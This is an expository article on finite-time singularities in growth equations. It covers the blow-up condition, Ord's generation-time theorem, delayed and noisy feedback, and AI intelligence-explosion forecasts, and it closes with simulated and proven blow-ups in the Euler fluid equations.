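# Finite-time singularities in growth forecasts: what an apparent blow-up does and does not show

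## What is a finite-time singularity in a growth curve?

A finite-time singularity is a date at which a quantity in a mathematical model grows beyond any finite value. Mathematicians also call it a blow-up and usually write the date as t*. The model gives a finite value at every moment before t*, but not at t* itself. Models with this property appear in fluid mechanics, demography, economics and finance. In the best known, world population diverges on 13 November 2026.

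AI has revived interest in such models. If AI systems increasingly do the research that produces better AI systems, progress could speed up further progress, and a simple equation for this feedback loop diverges at a calculable date. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies a randomised version of this equation and traces its origins to the population forecast.

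The word "singularity" also has looser uses. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* lists nine meanings that writers on technology have given it, including infinite progress in finite time, accelerating change, the arrival of superhuman intelligence and a horizon beyond which nobody can predict. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), notes that people now use "Singularity" for any very rapid take-off of AI, including kinds that never diverge.

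### Growth rates, doubling times and four shapes of growth

The growth rate of a quantity is its increase per unit of time, as a percentage of its current size. A town of 1,000 people that gains 20 in a year grows at 2 percent a year. If the growth rate is constant and compounds continuously, the time the quantity takes to double, called the doubling time, is 69 divided by the percentage. A quantity growing at 10 percent a year therefore doubles every 6.9 years.

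The table follows four quantities that all start at 1 and all start out growing at 10 percent a year.

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Doubly exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.65 | 1.91 | 2 |
| 7.5 | 1.75 | 2.12 | 3.06 | 4 |
| 8.75 | 1.88 | 2.40 | 4.05 | 8 |
| 9.9 | 1.99 | 2.69 | 5.43 | 100 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.72 | 5.57 | diverges |
| 20 | 3 | 7.39 | 595 | no value |

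Linear growth adds the same amount every year, so its percentage rate falls and each doubling takes longer. The first takes ten years and the next takes twenty. Exponential growth keeps the same percentage rate, so every doubling takes 6.9 years.

The last two columns are both super-exponential, meaning that the percentage growth rate itself keeps rising. In the doubly exponential column, that rate rises exponentially. The first three doublings take about 5.3, 3.4 and 2.5 years, and later ones keep getting shorter, but the total time they take still grows without limit. The quantity therefore has a finite value on every date, even though it reaches around 1 followed by 64 zeros by year 50. The hyperbolic quantity doubles after 5 years, then after another 2.5, then 1.25, and these times never add up to more than 10 years, so infinitely many doublings fit into one decade.

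*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) repeats the economist Robert Solow's joke that growing past every bound eventually is different from doing so "before Christmas."

### The equation and its date

Economists often model growth with a single equation that covers three of these shapes and many in between:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the growing quantity, dA/dt is its increase per unit of time, k is a constant that sets the pace, and r, the returns parameter, determines how strongly the size of A affects its further growth. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Ord (2026) explains that growth is linear when r = 0, quadratic when r = 1/2, and exponential when r = 1, while for any r above 1 the curve is a hyperbola that becomes vertical at a finite date. The border is at 1 because dividing both sides by A gives a percentage growth rate of kA^(r−1), which falls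 as A grows if r is below 1, stays constant if r equals 1, and rises if r is above 1.

Finding the date takes a few lines of calculus, which Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling singularities in macroevolution*, set out in an appendix. Put everything involving A on one side and time on the other:

A^(−r) dA = k dt

Then integrate from the start, when A has the value A₀, up to time t. For r above 1 the result rearranges to

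1/A^(r−1) = 1/A₀^(r−1) − (r − 1)kt

The right-hand side is just a straight line sloping downwards, and a line like that reaches zero. The left-hand side is one divided by a power of A, which can only approach zero if A grows without limit. Setting the line equal to zero gives the date of divergence:

t* = 1/((r − 1)kA₀^(r−1))

The hyperbolic column of the table is the case r = 2, A₀ = 1 and k = 0.1 a year. The formula gives t* = 10 years, and the solution is A = 10/(10 − t). This reaches 2 at year 5, 4 at year 7.5 and 8 at year 8.75, while the exponential with the same starting rate reaches only 2.7 by year 10. Each doubling takes half the time left before t*. At year 5, for example, five years are left and the next doubling takes 2.5 of them. After year 10 the formula gives meaningless negative values (−10 at year 11), and as Bellina and colleagues point out, the model's solution does not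 exist beyond t*.

Each doubling takes exactly half the remaining time only when r = 2. In general, it takes a share 1 − 2^(−(r−1)) of the remaining time, which is three quarters for r = 3 and about 7 percent for r = 1.1. For any given r, this share is the same for every doubling before t*.

The date can also be written in terms of the starting growth rate g, which equals kA₀^(r−1). Then t* = 1/((r − 1)g). A quantity now growing at 10 percent a year diverges in 10 years if r is 2, in 100 years if r is 1.1, and in 1,000 years if r is 1.01. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, stress that any r above 1 is enough, however small the excess. That is true, but the size of the excess sets the date, which makes forecasting difficult. If a researcher measures r as 1.1, give or take 0.1, and g is 10 percent, the divergence could come as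 early as 50 years from now or never come at all.

Doubling time also becomes ambiguous when the growth rate changes. In the worked example, a 10 percent rate would imply a doubling time of 6.9 years if it stayed constant, but because the rate rises, the doubling takes 5 years. Li and colleagues illustrate the effect of this ambiguity with an AI example that has an exponent of 1.39. If "a doubling time of 4.5 months" describes the current rate, the first doubling takes 3.94 months and the model diverges after 16.65 months. If it describes the actual length of the first doubling, the model diverges after 19.00 months. They present these figures as illustrations, not forecasts.

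### What pushes the exponent above 1

Ordinary reproduction gives an exponent of 1. With ample food, twice as many bacteria produce twice as many new bacteria, so the percentage growth rate stays the same. For the exponent r to exceed 1, doubling the quantity must more than double its rate of increase. Each unit then adds more when there are more units, so the percentage growth rate rises as the quantity grows.

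Human population is the classic candidate for a finite-time singularity. In Johansen and Sornette's account, people develop farming, medicine and fuels, which raise the number of people the Earth can support. A larger population therefore has a higher limit as well as more parents, so its percentage growth rate rises with its size.

Roodman gives the example of a toy economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people reinvest enough to raise every stock to two units. Doubling the labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling the technology, which makes the other inputs more productive, doubles it again, to 4. The next generation has four times as much to reinvest, so each stock grows by four units, from 2 to 6. Because each stock has tripled, output rises ninefold, to 36. After another generation,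 each stock is 42 and output is 1,764. Every stock grows by its own square each generation, which is a discrete version of growth with r = 2. If technology stays at one unit, the other stocks only double each generation and growth is exponential, so the acceleration in this example comes entirely from technology.

The loop proposed for AI has the same form and goes back to I. J. Good's 1965 idea of an "intelligence explosion". Ord retells a version from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI does the research that keeps computers getting faster. When speeds double, the AI researchers also run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes half a year, and the infinite series of doublings is over in four years.

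The toy economy produces enormous numbers but never reaches infinity, because each step multiplies one finite number by another. The differential equation diverges because it represents growth as continuous, with new ideas taking effect instantly and everywhere. Roodman observes that real innovations take time to spread, and that such lags prevent infinities. Bellina and colleagues go further and argue that the processes behind these curves happen in discrete steps, and that the singularity enters only with the continuous approximation. This is a good reason to doubt the infinity, but a much weaker reason to doubt the acceleration, since the toy economy's output of 1, 4, 36, 1,764 still grows by a larger factor at each step.

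### What the infinity might mean

Taken literally, a finite-time singularity means that a quantity becomes infinite at t*. The number of people or the amount of goods cannot become infinite, and forecasters who use these models rarely believe it will. Sandberg writes that "few, if any" find infinite progress plausible, and Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects it. Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, distinguish growth whose rate rises forever from growth that produces infinite output in finite time, and think basic physics rules out the second. They consider it possible for an economy to follow such a path for a while, until land or energy runs short.

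Some economists have rejected the equation because it diverges. Sandberg describes one such argument, which requires that knowledge never become infinite at a finite future date and never have been zero at a finite past date. The only power law that meets both conditions has r = 1, which gives exponential growth. Sandberg replies that a rough model of a complicated process shouldn't be expected to hold for all time. An equation can describe the present and near future well and still fail later. This seems right, and it also applies to exponential growth, which runs into limits if it continues long enough.

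A much more popular reading is that t* signals a change of regime. Johansen and Sornette hold that singularities do not occur in nature but "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime", and they compare them to the critical points of phase transitions. This reading has a modest and an ambitious version, which are easily confused. In the modest version, the equation must stop working somewhere before t* because a factor it left out starts to matter. Growth might then slow down and level off in an S-curve, as Genewein and colleagues say is typical of finite systems, and nothing dramatic need happen at t* itself. In the ambitious version, t* marks roughly when an actual upheaval will come. Bellina and colleagues object that the simple models contain no limiting factors, and so can't be used to predict when those factors will take effect. Supporting the ambitious version requires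 evidence from outside the equation.

A divergence can also be an artefact of the measure, with nothing infinite in the thing being measured. Ord gives the example of a machine that becomes perfectly reliable. Its average time between failures goes to infinity, while the share of tasks it completes correctly only rises to 100 percent.

Finally, the singularity may be an artefact of fitting a hyperbola to data that never followed one. The four quantities in the table show how easily this could happen. At year 2 the exponential stands at 1.22, the doubly exponential at 1.248 and the hyperbola at 1.25. An observer whose measurements are off by a few percent can't tell these three apart. The last two differ by about a fifth of one percent, even though only the hyperbola diverges, eight years later.

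## Which growth equations reach infinity, and which only grow very fast?

Evaluating a single integral shows whether growth reaches infinity in finite time or is only very fast, and this test works for many equations besides dA/dt = kA^r.

### Adding up the time each gain takes

Suppose the growth of A depends only on its current size, so that dA/dt = f(A), where f is always positive. A small gain dA then takes a time dA/f(A), just as a metre takes half a second at a speed of 2 metres per second. Adding up the times for all the gains between the starting size A₀ and infinity gives the date of divergence:

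t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If the integral is finite, A exceeds every finite value by t*. If the integral is infinite, A still passes every value eventually but stays finite on every date. Ord calls the requirement that the integral be finite the blow-up condition, and Li and colleagues use its older name, the Osgood condition.

The condition is easiest to understand by counting doublings. Each doubling takes a time roughly proportional to A/f(A), the reciprocal of the growth rate. With f = A, every doubling takes equally long, so infinitely many take forever. With f = A log A (natural logarithm), the growth rate is log A, which rises by the same amount at each doubling. The tenth doubling therefore takes about a tenth as long as the first, and the hundredth about a hundredth. But the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... grows without bound, though very slowly, so infinitely many doublings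 still take forever and there is no singularity.

Squaring the logarithm makes A reach infinity in finite time. With f = A(log A)², the doubling times shrink like 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, and this series adds up to about 1.64. With f = A^1.01, each doubling takes about 0.7 percent less time than the one before, so the doubling times form a geometric series that also has a finite sum.

Substituting L = log A gives the exact solutions. If dA/dt = A log A, then dL/dt = L, so L grows exponentially and A, which is e^L, grows doubly exponentially. If dA/dt = A(log A)², then dL/dt = L². This is the hyperbolic equation with r = 2, so L diverges at a finite date, and A diverges at the same date.

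The next table shows how many years each equation takes to multiply its starting value by a given factor. All four start at A = 2.72, where log A is 1, and initially grow at about 10 percent a year.

| dA/dt | 1,000-fold | Million-fold | 10^100-fold | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1A | 69 | 138 | 2,303 | never |
| 0.1A log A | 21 | 27 | 54 | never |
| 0.1A(log A)² | 8.7 | 9.3 | 9.96 | 10 |
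| 0.1A^1.01 | 66 | 128 | 891 | 990 |

The second and fourth rows show that knowing an equation diverges tells you very little about how fast it grows over any range you could observe. Only A^1.01 has a singularity, but A log A gives much faster growth at every size of practical interest. The growth rate of A^1.01 overtakes it only when A reaches about 10^281, and the observable universe has only around 10^80 atoms.

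There is no slowest equation that diverges in finite time. Ord lists a family that starts with A log A and A log A log(log A), adding one more nested logarithm each time. These grow as double exponentials, triple exponentials and upwards, but none of them diverges in finite time. Raising the last factor of any of them to any power above 1 makes it diverge.

The zone between exponential and singular growth looks very narrow, but Ord suggests one way that real growth could land in it. Let A be the number of AI researchers, and suppose each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of A, because researchers benefit a little from each other's work. Their combined contribution is then proportional to A log A. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had made a similar argument, quoted by Sandberg, that a network with twice as many users serves twice as many people, but its value to each of them rises only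 logarithmically. Ord grants that his example is fragile, since ideas that get harder to find could easily push growth out of the zone. The zone becomes much wider, however, once feedback takes time.

### Feedback that works in steps

The integral treats growth as continuous, but most feedback loops work in rounds. Ord gives the example of a microphone 30 metres from its own loudspeaker. The volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, because each louder sound has to cross the room before the microphone can pick it up. These steps are so short that a continuous equation describes the rising volume well, but the rounds in which AI systems help to build better ones can take months or years.

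Toby Ord, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative at Oxford University, wrote *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, which the research organisation Forethought published on 28 August 2026. Its central quantity is the generation time, the time that one trip round the feedback loop takes. After each trip, A rises by an amount that depends on its current size:

A(n+1) = A(n) + f(A(n))

If the generation time is fixed, no choice of f can produce a singularity, because only finitely many generations fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount. This is also why the toy economy in section 1 never reached infinity. The same is true if the generation time varies but never falls below some positive minimum, since the number of generations before any date is still finite.

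The hyperbola from section 1, dA/dt = 0.1A², diverges in year 10 when gains arrive continuously. If they arrive once a year instead, A is only 6.1 at year 10. It then reaches 20 at year 12, 398 at year 14, 26 million at year 16 and 70 trillion at year 17. With monthly steps, it passes 100 million before the end of year 11. A stays finite in both cases, but that would make little practical difference to anyone living through this growth.

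The example also shows why Ord insists on separating generation time from doubling time. In the last of those years A doubles about 21 times, or once every 17 days, and the doubling time keeps shrinking towards zero, but the generation time is still one year. A doubling time that shrinks towards zero indicates super-exponential growth, but it does not show that a singularity is coming.

What if the generation time shrinks too? Ord answers this with a theorem. Let T(n) be the duration of the nth trip round the loop, and ΔA(n) the gain it brings. Then A has a finite-time singularity exactly when two conditions hold:

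- the generation times T(1) + T(2) + T(3) + ... have a finite sum
- the gains ΔA(1) + ΔA(2) + ΔA(3) + ... add up to infinity

To prove this, suppose both conditions hold, and let t* be the total of the generation times. Because the gains add up to infinity, for any given level there is a trip that takes A past it. That trip ends before t*, since infinitely many more trips still have to fit in. So A passes every level before t*.

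If either condition fails, A does not reach infinity in finite time. If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many trips end before any given date, so A is finite on that date. If the gains have a finite sum, A never rises above its starting value plus that sum.

Ord calls the first condition the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about infinitely many steps in a finite time, and the second the boundlessness condition. Satisfying one by a wide margin doesn't make up for failing the other. For example, suppose the nth trip takes 1/n of a year and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A becomes 2, then 8, then 2,048, and after four trips and just over two years it has 620 digits. Yet A never reaches infinity in a finite time, because the times 1/n add up to infinity.

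Suppose instead that the nth trip takes 1/n^1.01 of a year and adds 1/n to A. A does diverge in this case, after about 100.6 years, but one year before then it is only about 460.

The theorem also applies to a growth rate that rises every month, which is easy to mistake for an approaching singularity. Suppose a measure of AI capability grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third. If the pattern continues, the measure is 67 times its starting value after ten months and about 81 million times after two years. But each increase takes a month, so the theorem's first condition fails and the measure never diverges.

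In the continuous version, if the growth rate rises linearly by 10 percentage points a month, Ord calculates that A grows as e^(0.05t²), which is also finite for every t. The growth rate is proportional to the square root of log A, so dA/dt increases more slowly than A log A and does not meet the blow-up condition.

### Computers that design faster computers

Solomonoff's series of ever faster doublings, described in section 1, passes both tests. The generation times of 2, 1, 0.5 and so on add up to 4 years, and the gains add up to infinity because speed doubles with each generation. The process therefore diverges even though it moves in steps.

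Solomonoff's own equations, from 1985, are a little richer than this simplified version. As Sandberg sets them out, C is the effective size of the computer science community, counting humans and machines, and x is the computing power a dollar buys. Spending on AI, at a rate R, adds to the community:

dC/dt = Rx

Meanwhile x grows exponentially at a rate proportional to C. Combining the two equations shows that dC/dt rises with C², so the blow-up condition holds. Suppose that C and x both start at 1 and that x initially doubles every four years. The model then diverges after a little over four and a half years with R = 1, about 11 years with R = 0.1, and about 21 and a half years with R = 0.01. Cutting spending a hundredfold therefore makes the time to divergence less than five times as long.

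The roboticist Hans Moravec asked how much weaker the feedback could be. In Sandberg's account, Moravec first assumed that computing speed rises exponentially with knowledge X and that computers produce the knowledge, so that dX/dt = e^X. The solution climbs slowly for most of the time before it diverges. Moravec thought this far too optimistic and tried weaker feedback. With dX/dt = X(1 + log X), knowledge grows doubly exponentially but never diverges. With dX/dt = X(1 + (log X)²), the solution is e^(tan t), which diverges when t reaches π/2.

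The difference is easier to see if growth happens in separate machine generations. Suppose the time needed to design a generation is inversely proportional to its speed. If the nth generation is n times as fast as the first, the design times add up to infinity. They have a finite total if the nth generation is n² times as fast. In that case, if the first generation takes two years, infinitely many generations are completed in about 3.3 years.

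All these models require the generation time to fall to zero, which Ord thinks is very unlikely. A new chip factory takes years and a training run takes months, and each probably has some minimum duration, however much AI speeds it up. If the generation time settles at a minimum while each trip still improves A by a fixed percentage, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than before. The super-exponential phase is then a transition from a slow exponential at human speed to a fast one at machine speed. A ceiling on A may later turn the fast exponential into an S-curve.

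### Overlapping loops and delays

Real laboratories run overlapping projects, so a model with separate steps may seem too crude. If 365 projects each take a year and one finishes every day, A rises in tiny daily steps, and a continuous curve describes it well. Does the singularity return in this case?

It doesn't, because the project that finishes today began a year ago, with the AI systems of a year ago. Overlap smooths the staircase without making the loop any shorter. The right continuous equation has a delay D in it:

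dA/dt = f(A(t − D))

This equation can't diverge in finite time if D is fixed. During the first stretch of length D, growth depends only on values from before the start, which are all finite, so A stays finite. Growth in each later stretch depends only on values from the one before it, so A stays finite there too.

Li and colleagues prove the same for a model of AI research in which new systems join the research effort after a fixed delay, while the difficulty of finding new ideas depends on the current state of the art. Any such delay, however short, removes the singularity, and growth that would have diverged becomes doubly exponential. With a three-month delay and their illustrative returns to research, log A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months.

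They add an important caveat: the proof doesn't cover systems that also have an instantaneous feedback channel. How strong would such a channel have to be? Suppose growth depends partly on the present value of A and partly on the delayed one:

dA/dt = kA(t)^a · A(t − D)^b

Over any interval of length D, the delayed factor is known and finite, so A can diverge only if a alone is above 1. With a = 0.5 and b = 1, the total exponent is 1.5 and A would diverge if D were zero, but any fixed delay prevents divergence. With a = 1.1, A diverges whatever the delay.

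So the case for a real singularity depends on whether the fastest loops are strong enough on their own. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* gives the software loop the shortest time lags and chip production, which needs new factories, the longest. Ord considers even faster loops that take seconds, such as an AI agent rewriting its own scaffold, the software that supplies a model with tools and instructions. These loops capture only a tiny part of what makes AI better at research, and Ord expects them to run out of improvements quickly if the model stays the same. That seems plausible, but it is an engineering judgement that we can't use the theorem to check.

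Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to Ord's argument about steps. The closest is a result from Li and colleagues, who show that in a model that also moves in steps, the date of divergence approaches that of the continuous equation as the steps get smaller and more frequent. In their basic model, however, each improvement speeds up research immediately, and the average wait for the next one shrinks towards zero as A grows. The waiting times have a finite sum by assumption, so the result is consistent with Ord's theorem but doesn't address the objection that real loops have a minimum length.

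A delay also has to be long to matter much in practice. If it is short compared with the time left before t*, the delayed curve stays close to the hyperbola until near t*. The monthly steps in the earlier example postponed the explosion by less than a year.

### Random noise

Real growth is never as smooth as the curves these equations produce. Adding random shocks to a model can change whether it diverges, depending on the kind of shock.

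In the random-step model of Li and colleagues, shocks arrive at random times and raise A by random amounts, but never lower it. The threshold is then still an exponent of 1, whatever the distribution of improvement sizes. Above it, the process is certain to diverge, and otherwise it never does. Only the date is uncertain. In their AI example from section 1, the date falls between 15.5 and 17.9 months in 90 percent of cases if each improvement raises A by 1 percent, and between 9.7 and 31.9 months if each improvement doubles A.

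Shocks that can also push A down may prevent the singularity. Ihor Kendiukhov, an economist at Humboldt University of Berlin, studied this case in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020). The paper first presents the model without shocks. Human engineers initially improve AI at a constant percentage rate. The model uses processor performance, which doubles every 18 months, as a proxy for intelligence. Once AI matches its engineers, it takes over their job, and its percentage growth rate becomes proportional to its own level, so dA/dt = kA².

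If human intelligence starts out 100 times ahead, AI catches up after about ten years and diverges to infinity 2.2 years later. Counting from 2019 puts the singularity at around 2030, which Kendiukhov regards as a lower bound. Each tenfold error in the initial gap moves that date by only a little under five years.

Kendiukhov then adds Brownian noise, a stream of independent random kicks at every instant:

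dA = kA² dt + σA² dW

dW is the kick and σ sets its strength. With k at 0.05, the noise-free version diverged after 25 periods. When σ was also set to 0.05, some simulated runs took off after about 26, 85 or 180 periods, and others did not take off within the 200 periods simulated. Kendiukhov concludes that large enough fluctuations can cancel the singularity for any reasonable length of time.

Xuerong Mao, Glenn Marion and Eric Renshaw proved in *Environmental Brownian noise suppresses explosions in population dynamics* (2002) that noise of this kind, however weak, prevents a class of population models from ever diverging, which is a stronger result than the simulations suggest. Kendiukhov's noisy equation is the simplest case, with one species.

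A change of variable shows why. Let u = 1/A, so that A diverges when u reaches zero. Without noise, u falls to zero in a straight line. With noise, the rules of stochastic calculus give

du = (−k + σ²/u) dt − σ dW

The new term σ²/u pushes u upwards, and the push grows without limit as u approaches zero. With probability 1, u never reaches zero. Instead, A fluctuates for ever around a long-run average of k/σ², which is 20 for the simulations above. The runs that took off must have been either large but finite surges or by-products of simulating a continuous equation in finite time steps. Kendiukhov notes that these explosions don't mathematically reach infinity.

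William Feller's test for explosion, from the 1950s, plays the same role for one-dimensional random growth as the blow-up condition does for smooth growth. It applies to equations of the form dA = b(A) dt + s(A) dW. The first step is to integrate 2b/s² up to A, take e to the power of minus the result, and integrate that over A up to infinity. If the final integral is infinite, A can't diverge. If it is finite, divergence may be possible, and a second integral determines whether it is.

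For Kendiukhov's noise, 2b/s² is 2k/(σ²A²), which shrinks fast enough as A grows that the exponential factor approaches a positive constant. The final integral is therefore infinite, so there is no explosion.

If the noise is instead σA dW, A fluctuates by the same typical percentage at every size. The final integral is then finite, and the equation diverges with probability 1 − e^(−2kA₀/σ²). With k = 0.1 and A₀ = 1, that probability is 99.3 percent for σ = 0.2 and 55 percent for σ = 0.5. When the equation doesn't diverge, A shrinks towards zero. Noise prevents divergence completely in Kendiukhov's equation because the percentage fluctuations there grow in proportion to A.

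Even this result depends on the version of stochastic calculus. The protective term σ²/u appears under Itô's version, which both Kendiukhov and Mao, Marion and Renshaw use. Under Stratonovich's version, which suits noise that fluctuates rapidly but smoothly, the term vanishes, u drifts down to zero, and A diverges with certainty.

Noise in both directions is realistic for an animal population, which a bad year can cut in half. It is less realistic for technology, because people rarely forget much of what they know at random, and the fluctuations would have to become stronger as knowledge grew. The suppression result is therefore a weak reason to expect noise to prevent a singularity in AI progress.

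### Why measured returns cannot settle the matter

Researchers could try to measure f directly by estimating how the growth of A responds to its size and checking whether the exponent r is above 1. Section 1 showed how uncertain the date becomes when r is close to 1. Even perfect measurements would leave a more basic problem unsolved.

The blow-up condition requires an integral up to infinity to be finite. The part of the integral over observed values of A is always finite, so whether the total is finite depends entirely on values of A larger than any observed. For example, if f rises as A^1.4 up to today's level and in proportion to A afterwards, there is no singularity, but there is one if the order is reversed. Ord concludes that, without strong assumptions about the form of f, local measurements can neither confirm nor rule out that an explosion is under way.

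This can happen even with smooth functions. The elasticity of f is the percentage change in f for a 1 percent change in A. For a power law, it is the exponent r. For A log A, it is 1 + 1/log A, which is above 1 whenever A is greater than 1. Researchers could therefore measure increasing returns forever in a process that has no singularity.

Suppose A now grows at 10 percent a year and its measured elasticity is exactly 1.1. A power law, a multiple of A log A and a multiple of A(log A)² can all match both figures, with a suitable choice of units. The power law diverges after 100 years and A(log A)² after 200, while A log A never diverges. After 20 years, the power law has multiplied A by 9.3, and each of the other two has multiplied it by 9.2. After 100 years, when the power law diverges, A log A has multiplied A by about 29 million.

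A theory of the mechanism can narrow the choice of equation. If there is good reason to think the same returns apply at every scale, a power law is the natural form and a measured exponent is substantial evidence. Without such a reason, Ord would still count an elasticity above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion, but would also look at how the elasticity is changing and how far the generation time can fall. One of the paper's policy suggestions is that leading AI laboratories report their generation times.

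In Kendiukhov's model, AI grows at a constant percentage rate for the first ten years, so the measured exponent is exactly 1. Growth data from that period can't be used to predict what will happen when AI takes over from its human engineers. If the growth rate then becomes proportional to the engineer's ability, the model diverges in just over two years. If the rate depends on the logarithm of that ability, as in another version Kendiukhov considers, the model never diverges.

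## How is a true blow-up told from rapid growth when the equation is known?

In fluid mechanics, unlike in growth forecasting, mathematicians know the equations exactly, so there is a definite answer to whether a solution reaches infinity. Finding that answer still took decades, and during that time several simulations appeared to show singularities that did not exist.

### What a singularity in a fluid would be

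Leonhard Euler wrote down the equations for a fluid without friction in 1757. The Euler equations treat the fluid as continuous, with a velocity and a pressure at every point, and apply Newton's second law to each small parcel. Parcels accelerate from high pressure towards low. The fluid is also incompressible, so squeezing it in one direction stretches it in another. The Navier–Stokes equations, from the nineteenth century, add viscosity, the friction between neighbouring parcels that move at different speeds.

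A singularity forms if a flow starts out smooth but its speed or rate of spin grows without limit somewhere in it within a finite time. Viscosity evens out differences in velocity, so a singularity is harder to produce in the Navier–Stokes equations than in the Euler equations.

The most likely route to a singularity is stretching. Vorticity, written ω, measures how fast the fluid spins around each point. When a flow stretches a spinning tube of fluid, the tube becomes thinner and spins faster, like a skater pulling in their arms. *Asymptotically self-similar blowup of the Hou-Luo model for the 3D Euler equations* (2021) uses the equation for this effect to explain why the problem is hard. For a parcel moving with the fluid, it reads

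dω/dt = ω · ∇u

where ∇u is the rate at which the velocity u varies from place to place. That rate is typically about as large as the vorticity itself, so the right-hand side looks like ω². If it really behaved like ω², vorticity would follow the hyperbola with r = 2 from section 1. But stretching also depends on the shape of the flow, and a flow can flatten or straighten its vortices in a way that makes the stretching much weaker. Counting powers therefore can't settle the question.

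### A blow-up that higher resolution removed

In 1993, Robert Kerr simulated two parallel vortex tubes spinning in opposite directions, each with a slight bend. The maximum vorticity appeared to grow in proportion to 1/(T − t) and the maximum speed in proportion to 1/√(T − t), with T = 18.7 in the simulation's units of time.

Mathematicians already had a good test for such claims. J. Thomas Beale, Tosio Kato and Andrew Majda proved in 1984 that a smooth solution of the Euler equations breaks down at time T exactly when

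∫ max|ω| dt, from 0 to T

is infinite. The integral runs over time, whereas the one in the blow-up condition runs over the size of the growing quantity. If vorticity grows as 1/(T − t), the integral is infinite. If it grows only as one over the square root of T − t, the integral is finite, even though that function also goes to infinity at T. No true solution of the Euler equations can therefore blow up at the slower rate, and anyone who sees it in a simulation knows that the simulation or the fit is wrong. Kerr's vorticity had the slowest power-law rate that passes.

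But the criterion applies to the exact solution, and a computer calculates only an approximate one, on a grid of points. In 2006, Thomas Hou and Ruo Li recomputed Kerr's flow on a much finer grid. They report in *Dynamic Depletion of Vortex Stretching and Non-Blowup* that the vorticity grew no faster than doubly exponentially and the speed stayed bounded up to t = 19, after the supposed singularity. The tubes flattened into thin sheets, which then rolled up, and the vortex lines near the most intense spin became relatively straight. In their data, stretching grew roughly as ω log ω rather than ω², and growth of this kind does not diverge in finite time (Section 2).

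In a second paper, *Numerical Study of Nearly Singular Solutions of the 3-D Incompressible Euler Equations*, Hou and Li first attribute Kerr's error to low resolution. Kerr used 192 grid points in the direction in which the sheets became thinnest, while they used 3,072. By t = 17, Kerr's vorticity maps showed ripples, a common sign that a grid is too coarse for the structures on it. Kerr had also filtered the starting flow to fit it onto the grid, which gave the vortices a spurious tail.

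The fit was weak too. Kerr's main evidence stopped at t = 17, with 9 percent of the time to the predicted singularity at T = 18.7 remaining. Between t = 15 and t = 17, the fitted hyperbola rises only 2.2-fold, which many other curves could match. It rises another 17-fold by t = 18.6, so data from that later period would have tested the fit better. If the hyperbola were right, multiplying the vorticity by the remaining time, T − t, would always give the constant c. Hou and Li found that this product falls rapidly to zero.

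They tested their results by repeating the calculation on three grids and with two numerical methods. A researcher can trust a simulated growth curve only until refining the grid starts to change it. Their two methods agreed on the maximum vorticity until about t = 18 and then drifted apart. By t = 19, they had only about eight grid points across the thinnest layer. So the evidence against a singularity at t = 18.7 is good, but it isn't a proof, and it doesn't exclude one much later. Kerr's later simulations of opposing vortices, published in 2013, also ended in super-exponential growth without a singularity.

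### A blow-up that held

Guo Luo and Thomas Hou then found a much better candidate. In *Potentially Singular Solutions of the 3D Incompressible Euler Equations* (2013), they simulated a frictionless fluid inside a cylinder, with the upper and lower halves swirling in opposite directions. Swirling fluid presses outwards on the wall, so the pressure there is lowest at the middle plane, where the swirl vanishes. This difference drives fluid along the wall towards that plane from both sides, and the vorticity becomes concentrated on the ring where the plane meets the wall.

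Luo and Hou described some earlier reports of blow-up in swirling flows as "almost certainly numerical artifacts". To avoid producing another, they used a grid whose points kept moving towards the most intense region. They followed the flow to t = 0.003505, by which time the maximum vorticity had risen about 300 million-fold. They predicted a singularity at about t = 0.0035056, so less than 0.02 percent of the time was left. The flow also passed the Beale–Kato–Majda test for a singularity and two geometric tests, which rule out a singularity if the vortex lines stay smooth enough near the most intense spin.

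This was far stronger evidence than Kerr's, but a simulation always stops at a finite value. Jiajie Chen and Thomas Hou then proved the blow-up with a two-part, computer-assisted proof. *Stable nearly self-similar blowup of the 2D Boussinesq and 3D Euler equations* (2022) contains the analysis, and Chen and Hou (2023) supply the rigorous numerics.

The main idea is to rescale the problem so that nothing in it is infinite. The equation dA/dt = A² shows how this works. Define V = (t* − t)A, and replace the time t with a new clock, s = −log(t* − t), which runs to infinity as t approaches t*. The equation becomes

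dV/ds = V² − V

The diverging solution A = 1/(t* − t) is now the constant V = 1. Similarly, a fluid singularity that keeps its shape as it shrinks becomes a fixed pattern when the units of length, speed and time change with it. A computer can calculate such a pattern to high accuracy.

The computed pattern is still only approximate, so the proof must show that an exact solution stays close to it. Let E be the distance between the two. In simplified form, the estimates give

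dE/ds ≤ −λE + CE² + ε

Here λ is the rate at which the rescaled flow damps small errors, the constant C limits how strongly errors reinforce each other, and ε measures how far the computed pattern is from solving the equations. If ε is smaller than λ²/(4C), an error that starts below λ/(2C) can never rise above it. With λ = 0.1 and C = 10, for example, an ε below 0.00025 keeps the error below 0.005 forever. The exact flow then stays near the pattern for all s, and in ordinary time it diverges. (A wrong guess for t* would produce an error that grows, so Chen and Hou let the scaling adjust to the flow.)

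The computer bounds these quantities with interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range guaranteed to contain the true value. Rounding errors widen the ranges but can't invalidate the result.

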